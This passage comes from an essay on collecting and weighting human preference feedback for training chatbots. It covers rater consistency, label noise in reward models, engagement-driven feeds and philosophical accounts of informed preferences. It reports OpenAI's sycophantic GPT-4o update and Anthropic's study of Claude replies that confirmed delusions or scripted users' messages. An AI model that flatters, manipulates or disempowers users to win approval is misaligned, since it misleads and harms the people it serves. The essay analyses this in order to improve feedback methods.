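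Liu and colleagues also treat a rater who remembers all her preferences exactly as the ideal, which makes sense for detecting carelessness but not for measuring independence. They propose paying raters according to their consistency, and prove that pay that rises steadily with the consistency score approaches the ideal result faster than a single bonus for passing a threshold. Raters who know about such a scheme might write down their answers.

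Another way to monitor raters is to compare their overall scores with their scores on separate criteria. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) worked out how reviewers for a machine-learning conference typically combined scores for soundness, presentation and contribution into an overall score, then measured how far each review departed from that pattern. Under a simplified model of the review process, they estimate that removing these departures would change nearly 16 percent of paper decisions. A large departure may come from a careless review or from a reviewer with unusual priorities. Correcting departures automatically would raise agreement by removing some of the reviewers' independence.

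None of these checks would reliably catch a rater who pastes every comparison into a chatbot, since the chatbot may well give consistent answers and plausible scores. A company could look for shared mistakes by including comparisons that have checkable answers and that a popular chatbot gets wrong. If raters working alone make the chatbot's mistakes 20 percent of the time and one rater makes them 70 percent of the time, she could be copying the chatbot on about 63 percent of these comparisons, since 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.2 is about 0.7. The same source might also have misled both her and the chatbot, so this result is a reason to look more closely, not proof that she cheated.

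Failing to detect such raters can greatly reduce the precision of the average. Suppose four of ten raters submit the same chatbot's answers, the other six work independently, and all ten have errors of the same size. The average of all ten is then only as precise as the average of about 4.5 independent raters, so averaging the six alone would be more precise.

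## What feedback from deployed systems shows

A company can mix repeated comparisons into a paid rater's work, but ordinary users rate a chatbot only when they choose to, usually by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply. However, users can see what happens after they act on a reply. Someone who sends a message that a chatbot drafted will find out how the recipient took it, though the company may never learn this.

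### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It finished the rollout on a Friday, noticed by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. As well as flattering them, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

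OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

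OpenAI had tested the model before release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' reactions and released it. It later called this "the wrong call".

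The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also used in training. OpenAI also looks at side-by-side preferences and usage patterns in these tests. If a model has learned to get a thumbs-up by agreeing with people, counting those ratings will make it look better.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The diagnosis is plausible, but the episode didn't test it. Neither account mentions asking people who had liked a reply to judge it again, so we don't know how many would have changed their minds.

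User feedback helped OpenAI notice the problem over the weekend. That feedback may have come partly from people who liked the model at first and then tired of it, or entirely from people who disliked it from the start. How much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the problem is also unknown, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment.

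In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving how it measures usefulness over the long term. Companies can easily record whether people keep coming back, but that doesn't distinguish people who find ChatGPT useful from people who can no longer make decisions without it.

### How users rated disempowering conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The two lead researchers worked at Anthropic. They call a conversation disempowering to the extent that it leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgments that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values. Transcripts rarely show a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these harms. They used Claude itself to look for signs such as the chatbot confirming a delusion,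 or a user asking it to script every message to a partner.

The researchers' main sample was 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, which they checked for three kinds of potential harm. The most common at the severe level was potential for false beliefs, found in about one conversation in 1,300 (0.076 percent). When they included moderate cases and combined all three kinds, the rate was about 8 percent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1 percent in those about software development.

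The ratings came from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, in which users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of harm, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. Sharma and colleagues found similar patterns in every subject area, so the higher ratings don't only reflect users being more generous about some subjects, such as relationships, than others, such as coding.

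Users never saw an alternative, so the ratings don't prove that they preferred the disempowering replies. They might also have given a thumbs-up to a more careful reply. But if they had noticed the problem and disliked it, their ratings should have been lower.

The researchers also looked in the transcripts for signs that harm had actually happened. Ratings were still above average when someone appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when someone appeared to have acted against their values or adopted the chatbot's moral judgment. The low ratings may not reflect what people generally think once they have seen the consequences, because the researchers often recognised these cases by the user's expressions of regret, and people who have just complained about a chatbot's advice are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up.

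The high ratings from people with false beliefs are more informative. Most of those who had acted on such beliefs, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator, still held them. They would probably give the same rating if asked again, like the television buyer before she learns about the resolution.

Sharma and colleagues found that choosing replies with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones didn't much change the share that were disempowering. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, had Claude answer each one up to 32 times, and kept the answer that the reward model scored highest. The reward model was therefore less biased towards disempowering replies than users' thumbs ratings would suggest, but it didn't discourage them either. The result is a little uncertain because the model used to identify disempowering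 replies sometimes classified similar ones differently.

### Why voiced regret can't give a rate

The researchers grouped together about 50 cases in which people used Claude's drafts or coaching to message romantic interests, former partners or relatives. Many later told Claude that they regretted it, that the words hadn't felt like their own, or that they should have trusted their intuition. Some of the messages led to rejection or made a conflict worse.

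Across the whole sample, Sharma and colleagues found signs of actions that went against the user's values in about 270 conversations, or 0.018 percent. This figure can't be converted into a rate of regret, because the researchers could see regret only if the person went back to the same conversation and mentioned it. Anyone who opened a new chat, complained to a friend or gave up on the chatbot looks the same in the data as someone who was satisfied.

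Counting only the people who return doesn't solve this. Suppose 1,000 people each send a message that a chatbot wrote, and 200 regret sending it.

| Who returns to the conversation | Regretful users who return | Satisfied users who return | Apparent rate of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the regretful, 40% of the satisfied | 20 | 320 | 6% |
| 40% of the regretful, 10% of the satisfied | 80 | 80 | 50% |

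The true rate is 20 percent in both rows. The first row could arise if satisfied users come back for help with the next message. The second could arise if satisfied users no longer need the chatbot and the others come back to complain. The transcripts don't show which row is closer to the truth.

Sharma and colleagues say that their figures for actual harm are probably a lower bound. The figures do miss regret that users never voice, but mistakes by the classifier could inflate them. The 270 cases came from roughly 13,000 conversations with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm. If Claude wrongly flagged one in a hundred of those conversations, nearly half of the 270 cases would be false alarms. The researchers report that Claude's severity ratings were within one level of a person's more than 95 percent of the time, but on a four-level scale that standard is too loose to rule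 out errors of this size.

### What people click on and what they want to see

Social media companies have dealt with a similar problem for longer. They rank posts mainly by engagement, which means predicting what a user will click on, share or linger over. Some also show users a post and ask, for example, "How interested are you in this post?"

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, summarise what 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed on at a workshop about such surveys. Many platforms train models to predict people's survey answers and use the predictions in ranking. The answers usually correlate with the measures that platforms use to track harmful or low-quality content, and using them can make people more likely to stay on the platform. These claims are the consensus of insiders, and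 the summary gives no figures to check them against. Survey answers are much rarer than clicks and therefore harder to predict, so rankings still depend mostly on engagement.

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users for a controlled comparison. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

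Participants liked the tweets Twitter's algorithm chose only slightly more than the recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. They liked the political tweets it chose less than the recent political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations, and those it chose were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform when the algorithm chooses the tweets. A company that looked only at time spent would have missed that users did not prefer the political tweets its algorithm picked.

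The algorithm's set of tweets was angrier than the set of recent tweets, even though both drew at least in part on the same person's choices of whom to follow. The recent tweets make this comparison useful because an angry feed on its own might simply reflect a person's choice of angry accounts.

The study compares two ways of choosing tweets, not one person's first and second reactions to the same tweet. Participants gave their opinions soon after seeing each tweet rather than later. The survey also asked whether each tweet's author was angry and whether political tweets expressed hostility to the other side. Those questions may have prompted participants to reflect, or hinted at which tweets they ought to disapprove of.

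The researchers then built a third feed for each participant from the ten tweets the participant had most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less partisanship than the algorithm's feed. But the improvement was one-sided, because participants had mostly removed tweets from their political opponents and attacks on their own side. The proportion of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same.

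That result could partly reflect the small pool of about 20 tweets per person, half of which the algorithm had picked for engagement. Participants could answer only yes, no or indifferent, which left many ties that the researchers broke at random. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead, the feed contained far less hostility to opponents without showing people more of their own side. But asking people what they want doesn't guarantee a considered preference. Someone can sincerely want to read insults about her opponents and still think, after reflection, that she would be better off without them.

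In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined the feeds of 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to see whether the values in the posts X promotes match the values users say they hold.

### Who answers a later question

A company could message users a few weeks after a conversation to ask how they judge it now. The users who reply may not be typical, and even the mix of users who click thumbs up or down seems to change over time. Among the Claude conversations that users rated, the share with potential for harm rose during 2025. Sharma and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that users had fewer ordinary failures to complain about as models improved, so personal conversations made up more of what they rated.

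The company could compare the first ratings of people who replied with those of people who didn't, then give more weight to replies from under-represented kinds of users. This corrects only for differences that the first ratings predict, so it would have helped very little in the shopping experiment, where buyers' first ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback had no clear relation to how well it had served them.

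A better approach is to choose a small random sample of the people who ignored the message and pay them enough that nearly all of them answer. Their answers can then represent everyone who didn't reply. If 10 percent of users reply to the first message, the paid answers should count for 90 percent of the result, even if there are far fewer of them.

Events between a conversation and a later question about it can also affect the answer. If OpenAI had asked users in May 2025 about GPT-4o replies from late April, some might have read that the company had withdrawn the model for flattering people. That news would have given them a new reason to doubt the replies, but also a strong hint about which answer OpenAI expected.

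### Adding a later question to an A/B test

None of these sources includes a control group for later ratings. A/B tests could supply one, because they already divide users at random between two versions of a model. A company would only need to ask both groups the same question a few weeks later about a randomly chosen conversation. A clear difference in their answers would be due to the model version.

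Suppose 70 percent of one group and 65 percent of the other still think the chatbot's advice was good. The company would need about 1,400 replies per group to detect that difference reliably. If one person in 20 replies, it would have to message 28,000 people in each group. OpenAI said at the time of the GPT-4o update that 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, so finding enough users would not have been difficult.

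The test could still give a misleading result if different kinds of people stop using each version. A flattering model might keep the users it misleads and lose those who notice the flattery, and a survey of the remaining users would make the model look better than it was. The company should therefore send the question to everyone who took part in the test, including people who no longer use the chatbot.

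## Which answer to train on

A company that asks raters again gets two answers from each, and some pairs will conflict. It has to decide which answer to train on and whether second answers are worth paying for, since it could spend the same money on first answers from new raters.

### New raters or second answers

Suppose people score a reply. Their opinions differ, with a variance of 1, and each person's own answers also vary from one occasion to the next, again with a variance of 1. If n people each answer k times, the variance of the overall average is

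(variance between people + variance within a person / k) / n

Asking 100 people once gives an average with a variance of 2/100, or 0.02. Asking 50 people twice takes the same number of answers but gives a variance of 1.5/50, or 0.03. The second answers average out some of each person's wavering but not the differences between people. New raters therefore give a more precise average unless everyone has the same opinion, in which case the two plans are equally precise.

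Recruitment costs can change this. If finding and training a rater costs as much as four answers, asking each rater twice lowers the variance by 10 percent for the same money. But raters can usually judge new comparisons instead, which also spreads the cost of recruiting them over more answers.

Second answers are more useful for finding out why scores vary. Only wavering can make one person's two answers differ, so the 50 pairs of scores show how much of the variance comes from wavering and how much from disagreement. The 100 single scores show only the total variance of 2.

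Second answers also help when first answers are wrong in the same direction. Suppose a false claim in the reply raises everyone's first score by half a point. The average of 100 first scores then has an expected squared error of 0.02 + 0.5², or 0.27. If 50 people learn that the claim is false and score the reply again, the average of their second scores has an expected squared error of 0.04.

Once the developer knows the claim is false, however, she can reduce the error to 0.02 by telling 100 new raters the truth before they answer. The second answers helped her discover that the claim affected people's scores, but after that it is cheaper to ask informed people once.

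### Ways to use conflicting answers

Suppose a rater compares replies A and B three times over several weeks, choosing A twice and then B. A developer could train on the first answer, the latest answer, or the share of answers favoring each reply, which is 0.67 for A.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual training method, in which every label is a firm choice between two replies. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) uses shares instead, which it obtains from the votes of several people or from an AI system's scores. The same idea works for one person's repeated answers. If q is the share for A and p is the probability that the reward model gives to A, the Bradley-Terry penalty becomes

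−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

When A's lead over B grows by a small amount, the penalty changes by (p − q) times that amount. A larger lead therefore lowers the penalty when p is below q and raises it when p is above q, so the penalty is smallest when p equals q. A label of 0.67 trains the reward model to predict that A wins 67 percent of the time, or a lead of about 0.7 points. With a label of 1, a larger lead always lowers the penalty, so only the other comparisons and the limits of training stop the lead from growing.

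The share is a good label if the rater has a steady leaning and her three answers are random draws from it. If she changed her mind, the share may describe a view she never held. In the earlier example, the television buyer had a 69 percent chance of preferring the false reply before she learned the truth and a 27 percent chance afterwards. The average is 48 percent, so the reward model would score the false reply almost as high as the honest one, although informed buyers prefer the honest one by nearly three to one.

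A compromise is to count recent answers more heavily, as in work by Son and colleagues that Keswani and colleagues cite. If each answer counts twice as much as the one before, the rater who chose A, A and B gets a label of 3/7, or 0.43, which now favours B. This weighting makes sense if she learned something before her third answer, but if she was tired by then, it gives the most weight to her worst answer.

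Lowering the weight of an unstable comparison has a different effect from training on a share. Halving the weight halves the penalty for every value of p, so the same p still gives the lowest penalty. The comparison has less influence on the reward model, but its label still pulls the model towards the same prediction. Lowering the weight suits a rater with no opinion, because training on her share of 0.5 would treat the two replies as equally good, which she never judged them to be.

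Dropping comparisons altogether can exaggerate preferences. Suppose a developer asks every rater twice and drops the pairs on which the two answers differ. A rater who favours A 80 percent of the time will choose A both times on 64 percent of pairs and B both times on 4 percent. Among the remaining pairs, 94 percent of her labels favour A, and A's lead in log-odds doubles from 1.4 to 2.8. The lead doubles whatever her leaning, because keeping only matching pairs squares the odds. The order of the replies stays the same, but the reward model overstates the gap between them. The developer also loses a larger share of close calls than of clear ones, and close calls show how people make trade-offs.

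Other methods try to correct for errors in the labels. If a developer knows that 10 percent of labels were reversed by accident, she can work out that 74 percent support for A means 80 percent of people really prefer it. But suppose nobody made a mistake, and 10 percent of raters chose B because they had checked A's source and found it was false. The same correction turns the 90 percent support for A into 100 percent, so it removes the only informed answers.

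### How much damage wrong labels do

Wu tested how wrong labels affect reward models, using 160,800 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the better reply. Wu reversed the labels on a random 10, 20, 30 or 50 percent of the pairs and trained two kinds of reward model on each version, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion.

Wu then tested the models on 8,552 pairs with their original labels. The margin is the average amount by which a model scored the chosen reply above the rejected one. Wu estimated that the margin halved when 16.3 percent of training labels were wrong for the smaller model and 32.6 percent for the larger one. Accuracy, meaning how often the model gave the chosen reply the higher score, changed much less. In the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10 percent of labels were wrong and by 4.5 points when 30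 percent were, and it reached chance only at 50 percent.

The Bradley-Terry formula predicts roughly this pattern. If 90 percent of raters prefer A and someone reverses 16.3 percent of the labels at random, 77 percent of the labels still favour A, and its lead in Bradley-Terry score falls from 2.2 to 1.2 points. With enough labels, A stays ahead until random reversals reach half of them. So a smaller margin partly reflects an appropriate drop in the model's confidence.

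The damage matters more when a developer uses the scores to pick the best of many replies. Wu had a language model write 64 replies to each of 200 prompts and kept the reply that each reward model scored highest. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected replies. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the selected replies improved on a randomly chosen one, and at 50 percent the improvement disappeared.

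This didn't show up in the faulty reward models' own scores for the winners, which kept rising as the models had more replies to choose from, even when half of the labels were wrong. Random scores would rise too, because the highest of 64 numbers tends to be higher than the highest of eight. The comparison somewhat favors the original labels, because the model that graded the winners was trained on them.

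The effect of wrong labels also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. When Wu reversed the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest margins, the smaller model disagreed with the version trained on uncorrupted labels on 40 percent of the test pairs. Disagreement was 23 percent when Wu reversed the 30 percent with the largest margins, and about 20 percent when Wu reversed a random 30 percent. Wu suggests that pairs with small margins contribute most to what a reward model learns. This may be only part of the explanation, since a reversed label on a pair with a large margin should also carry a large penalty.

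### Why unstable raters are not random swaps

Wu warns that if many labels are unstable, real datasets may be close to the point where the margin halves. But the share of wrong labels can be lower than the flip rate. If every rater gives their usual answer with the same probability and 20 percent of answers change on a retest, only about 11 percent of individual answers go against the rater's usual choice.

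Those answers are also in the original data, so they don't add new error. Wu accepts that the reversals added to existing noise, and estimates that noise at 10 to 15 percent because researchers and raters had agreed on about 63 percent of the pairs. This estimate may be too low, since 63 percent agreement would imply an error rate of about 25 percent if both groups made independent errors at the same rate.

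Real mistakes also depend on which replies are compared. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) models the chance of a correct label as a function of the rater's ability and the difference in quality between the replies. In one of its examples, raters label 72.5 percent of pairs correctly, and doubling the variance in quality raises this to 77.8 percent. The paper recommends having raters compare replies to different prompts, which differ more in quality on average. That should reduce errors, but partly because raters would get easier comparisons in place of close ones.

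Wu's experiment with small margins is closer to how people waver, but it overstates how often they do, because Wu reversed every label in that group. A rater choosing at random would reverse only half of them, and on most contested pairs, participants in the kidney studies went against their usual choice far less than half the time.

In another respect, random swaps are too mild. When a false claim misleads most raters, the wrong reply gets the higher score, which random swaps alone would almost never cause. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of preference data, that picked the wrong reply in nearly half of the examples. Nobody noticed for months, and only manual inspection revealed the bug.

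### The case for informed preferences

Choosing between a person's first and later answers also raises the philosophical question of why the later one should count for more. Philosophers have discussed this mostly in connection with well-being. A simple theory holds that something is good for a person if she wants it. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. Marrying him could make her miserable, even though it is exactly what she wants.

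Full-information theories, such as the one Richard Brandt defended in 1979, avoid this problem by asking what a person would want if she knew everything relevant. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, illustrates an awkward consequence of such theories with the example of an uneducated labourer. If he were fully informed, he would have learned mathematics and might love proving theorems, but that hardly makes a difficult theorem good for him as he is.

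Peter Railton's version deals with this by treating the informed self as an adviser. It defines a person's good as what his informed self would want him to want in his actual situation. The mathematician might recommend something other than the theorem because he sees that his uneducated self would hate it.

David Enoch objected that theories like these have no good reason to prefer informed desires. People replace the battery in a watch because there is a correct time for it to show. If the watch determined the time, whatever it showed would be right and nobody would need to improve it. Enoch argued that if a person's desires similarly determine what is good for her, better information has nothing to correct. Philosophers who require desires to be informed, he concluded, must either believe that some things are good whatever people want, or be adjusting the theory until it gives the answers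 they like.

Sobel replies that the information corrects the person's picture of the option, so we don't need an independent standard of what is good. Someone who wants a thing only because she is wrong about it wants what she imagines rather than what she will get. The television buyer, for example, preferred a response that recommended an 8K television, but the television she had in mind didn't exist. Her later answer is more plausibly about the advice she actually received.

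### How much information is possible

Sobel had earlier argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that full-information theories were unworkable. To compare two possible lives, the informed self needs to know what living each one is like, but some experiences rule out others. For example, someone who has had many kisses can't find out what a first kiss would be like for a person who has never had one.

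The adviser could forget each life before trying the next. But then it might reach a different verdict in each life, and it isn't clear which verdict to use. Murphy (1999) also quotes Sobel's worry that the limits these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". A being without those limits might not care about things the way people do.

*Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) describes the ideal behind these theories as a bird's-eye view of one's possible lives. A review by Norlin (1995) sets out Rosati's two main objections. The first is that a person may have no reason to care what her fully informed adviser wants. Suppose she hurts her friends by pointing out their faults. The adviser has to feel empathy to understand how much this hurts them. If she has no empathy herself, she may not care about the adviser's wishes, just as someone who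 hates chocolate needn't order it because an imaginary chocolate lover would.

Rosati's second objection is that such an adviser may be impossible. Suppose someone is choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of deliberate insensitivity. To appreciate each life fully, the adviser would have to be the kind of person who lives it. But an adviser that could become either person would have no character of its own on which to base a preference.

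Norlin thinks Rosati hasn't shown that the adviser is impossible, and points out that her objections apply only to theories that require complete information. They may not apply to a theory based on what a person would want if she knew as much as she is capable of knowing. *Against utilitarianism*, an online discussion of Sobel's 1994 paper, similarly suggests dropping the requirement that the adviser never make a mistake. Loeb (1995) instead recommends abandoning the full-information approach.

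Most re-queries require much less of the rater than these theories do. The buyer needs one fact about a television, and learning it doesn't change who she is. Advice about leaving a religious community is harder, because a rater can read about both ways of life but may be unable to appreciate either fully without coming to share its values. The case for training on a rater's later answer instead of her first gets weaker the more the information changes her.

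### The case for the first answer

The first answer has the advantage that the developer has had fewer chances to influence it. Before a second answer, she chooses which facts and arguments to show the rater, when to ask again and when to stop. Suppose a rater has a 20 percent chance of choosing A each time, and the developer, who likes A, keeps asking until the rater chooses it or has answered five times. The rater will end up with A 67 percent of the time, or 97 percent if he has no preference and is equally likely to choose either answer each time.

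A developer can do this without meaning to cheat. If a rater's second answer seems wrong to her, she may sincerely conclude that the rater needs more information, and if it seems right, that the rater has thought enough. She is then adjusting the procedure to reach an answer she already had in mind, which is Enoch's complaint in practice.

Sobel's defence of informed desires suggests a remedy. He compares finding a person's informed preferences to carefully testing which ice cream she likes best. The testers might cleanse her palate between flavours, vary the order and work in double-blind conditions, without knowing which flavour anyone hopes will win. A developer could similarly fix the information, the number of questions and the rule for choosing between answers before she sees any results. She should apply the rule to everyone she asks again, including people whose answers didn't change.

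Fixed rules don't protect a rater from information that changes her in ways she would reject. Shemmer imagines someone whose fully informed self has gone through a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. The convert wants his actual self to follow him, but his actual self has no good reason to. Shemmer proposes that an informed self should give only advice that it could, at least in principle, justify to the actual person or to someone he has reason to trust.

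A developer can use this as a test. If the developer can't justify the new answer with a reason the rater would have accepted when she gave the old one, the old answer is the safer label. For example, the buyer would have accepted "the television has no 8K" as a reason to change her answer, but not "you would agree if you had spent a month talking to our chatbot."

The case for training on a rater's first answer is weakest when someone has already influenced that answer. The chatbot misled the buyer before anyone asked her to rate it, so keeping her first answer would preserve the chatbot's influence rather than protect her own judgment.

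### Growth or fatigue

Keswani and colleagues argue that when people's moral views change, the preference an AI system should follow depends on the reason for the change. For example, the participants who simplified their decisions may have done so because they were tired or because they had worked out what they thought.

A developer could test whether raters simplify their approach because they are tired or because they have settled on a view by randomly giving some people 20 pairs per session and others 60. If only those with 60 pairs simplify, fatigue is the likely cause. If both groups simplify equally and keep to the simpler approach after a long break, they have probably settled on a view.

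Different causes call for different labels:

| Why the answers changed | Evidence for it | What to train on |
|---|---|---|
| Raters wavered at random | A control group changes just as often, and equally in both directions | The share of all answers |
| Raters learned a relevant fact | They move further than the control group, and agree once they have seen both sides' facts | The later answer |
| Raters revised their standards | They apply the new standard to unfamiliar replies weeks later, without a reminder | The later answer |
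| Raters were tired | They make more mistakes on obvious pairs, and recover after a rest | The earlier answer |
| Raters felt pressure to change | Their answers follow hints about what the experimenter expects | The first answer |
| Raters had no opinion | They choose "no opinion" when the form allows it | Neither answer |

Most of this evidence is about groups, so it supports a rule for a type of comparison better than a judgment about one person's label. A rater's answer can also change for several reasons at once. A rater who learns a fact at the end of a long session may be better informed but also less careful. In that case, the best label may come from new raters who see the fact while they are fresh.

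Some participants in the kidney study used many facts throughout and kept changing their answers. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants may not have formed their preferences yet, in which case a developer should show them more cases and wait. Alternatively, the participants may want to treat each patient individually because so much is at stake. In that case, the developer could train on their current preferences and point out their inconsistencies to them.

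To tell such cases apart, Keswani and colleagues want researchers to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. A participant might say that she stopped considering how much patients used to drink because she decided it was unfair to punish them for it. That sounds more like growth than fatigue, but the choice blindness experiments show that people can explain choices they never made. Her reason is more convincing if it predicts her later choices, for example if she also starts to ignore patients' criminal records.

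Even then, the developer would know only that the new view is the participant's own. Someone else might think that past drinking should count and that the participant has made a moral mistake. Retesting can't settle that disagreement, and a developer who calls the change growth is relying partly on their own moral views.
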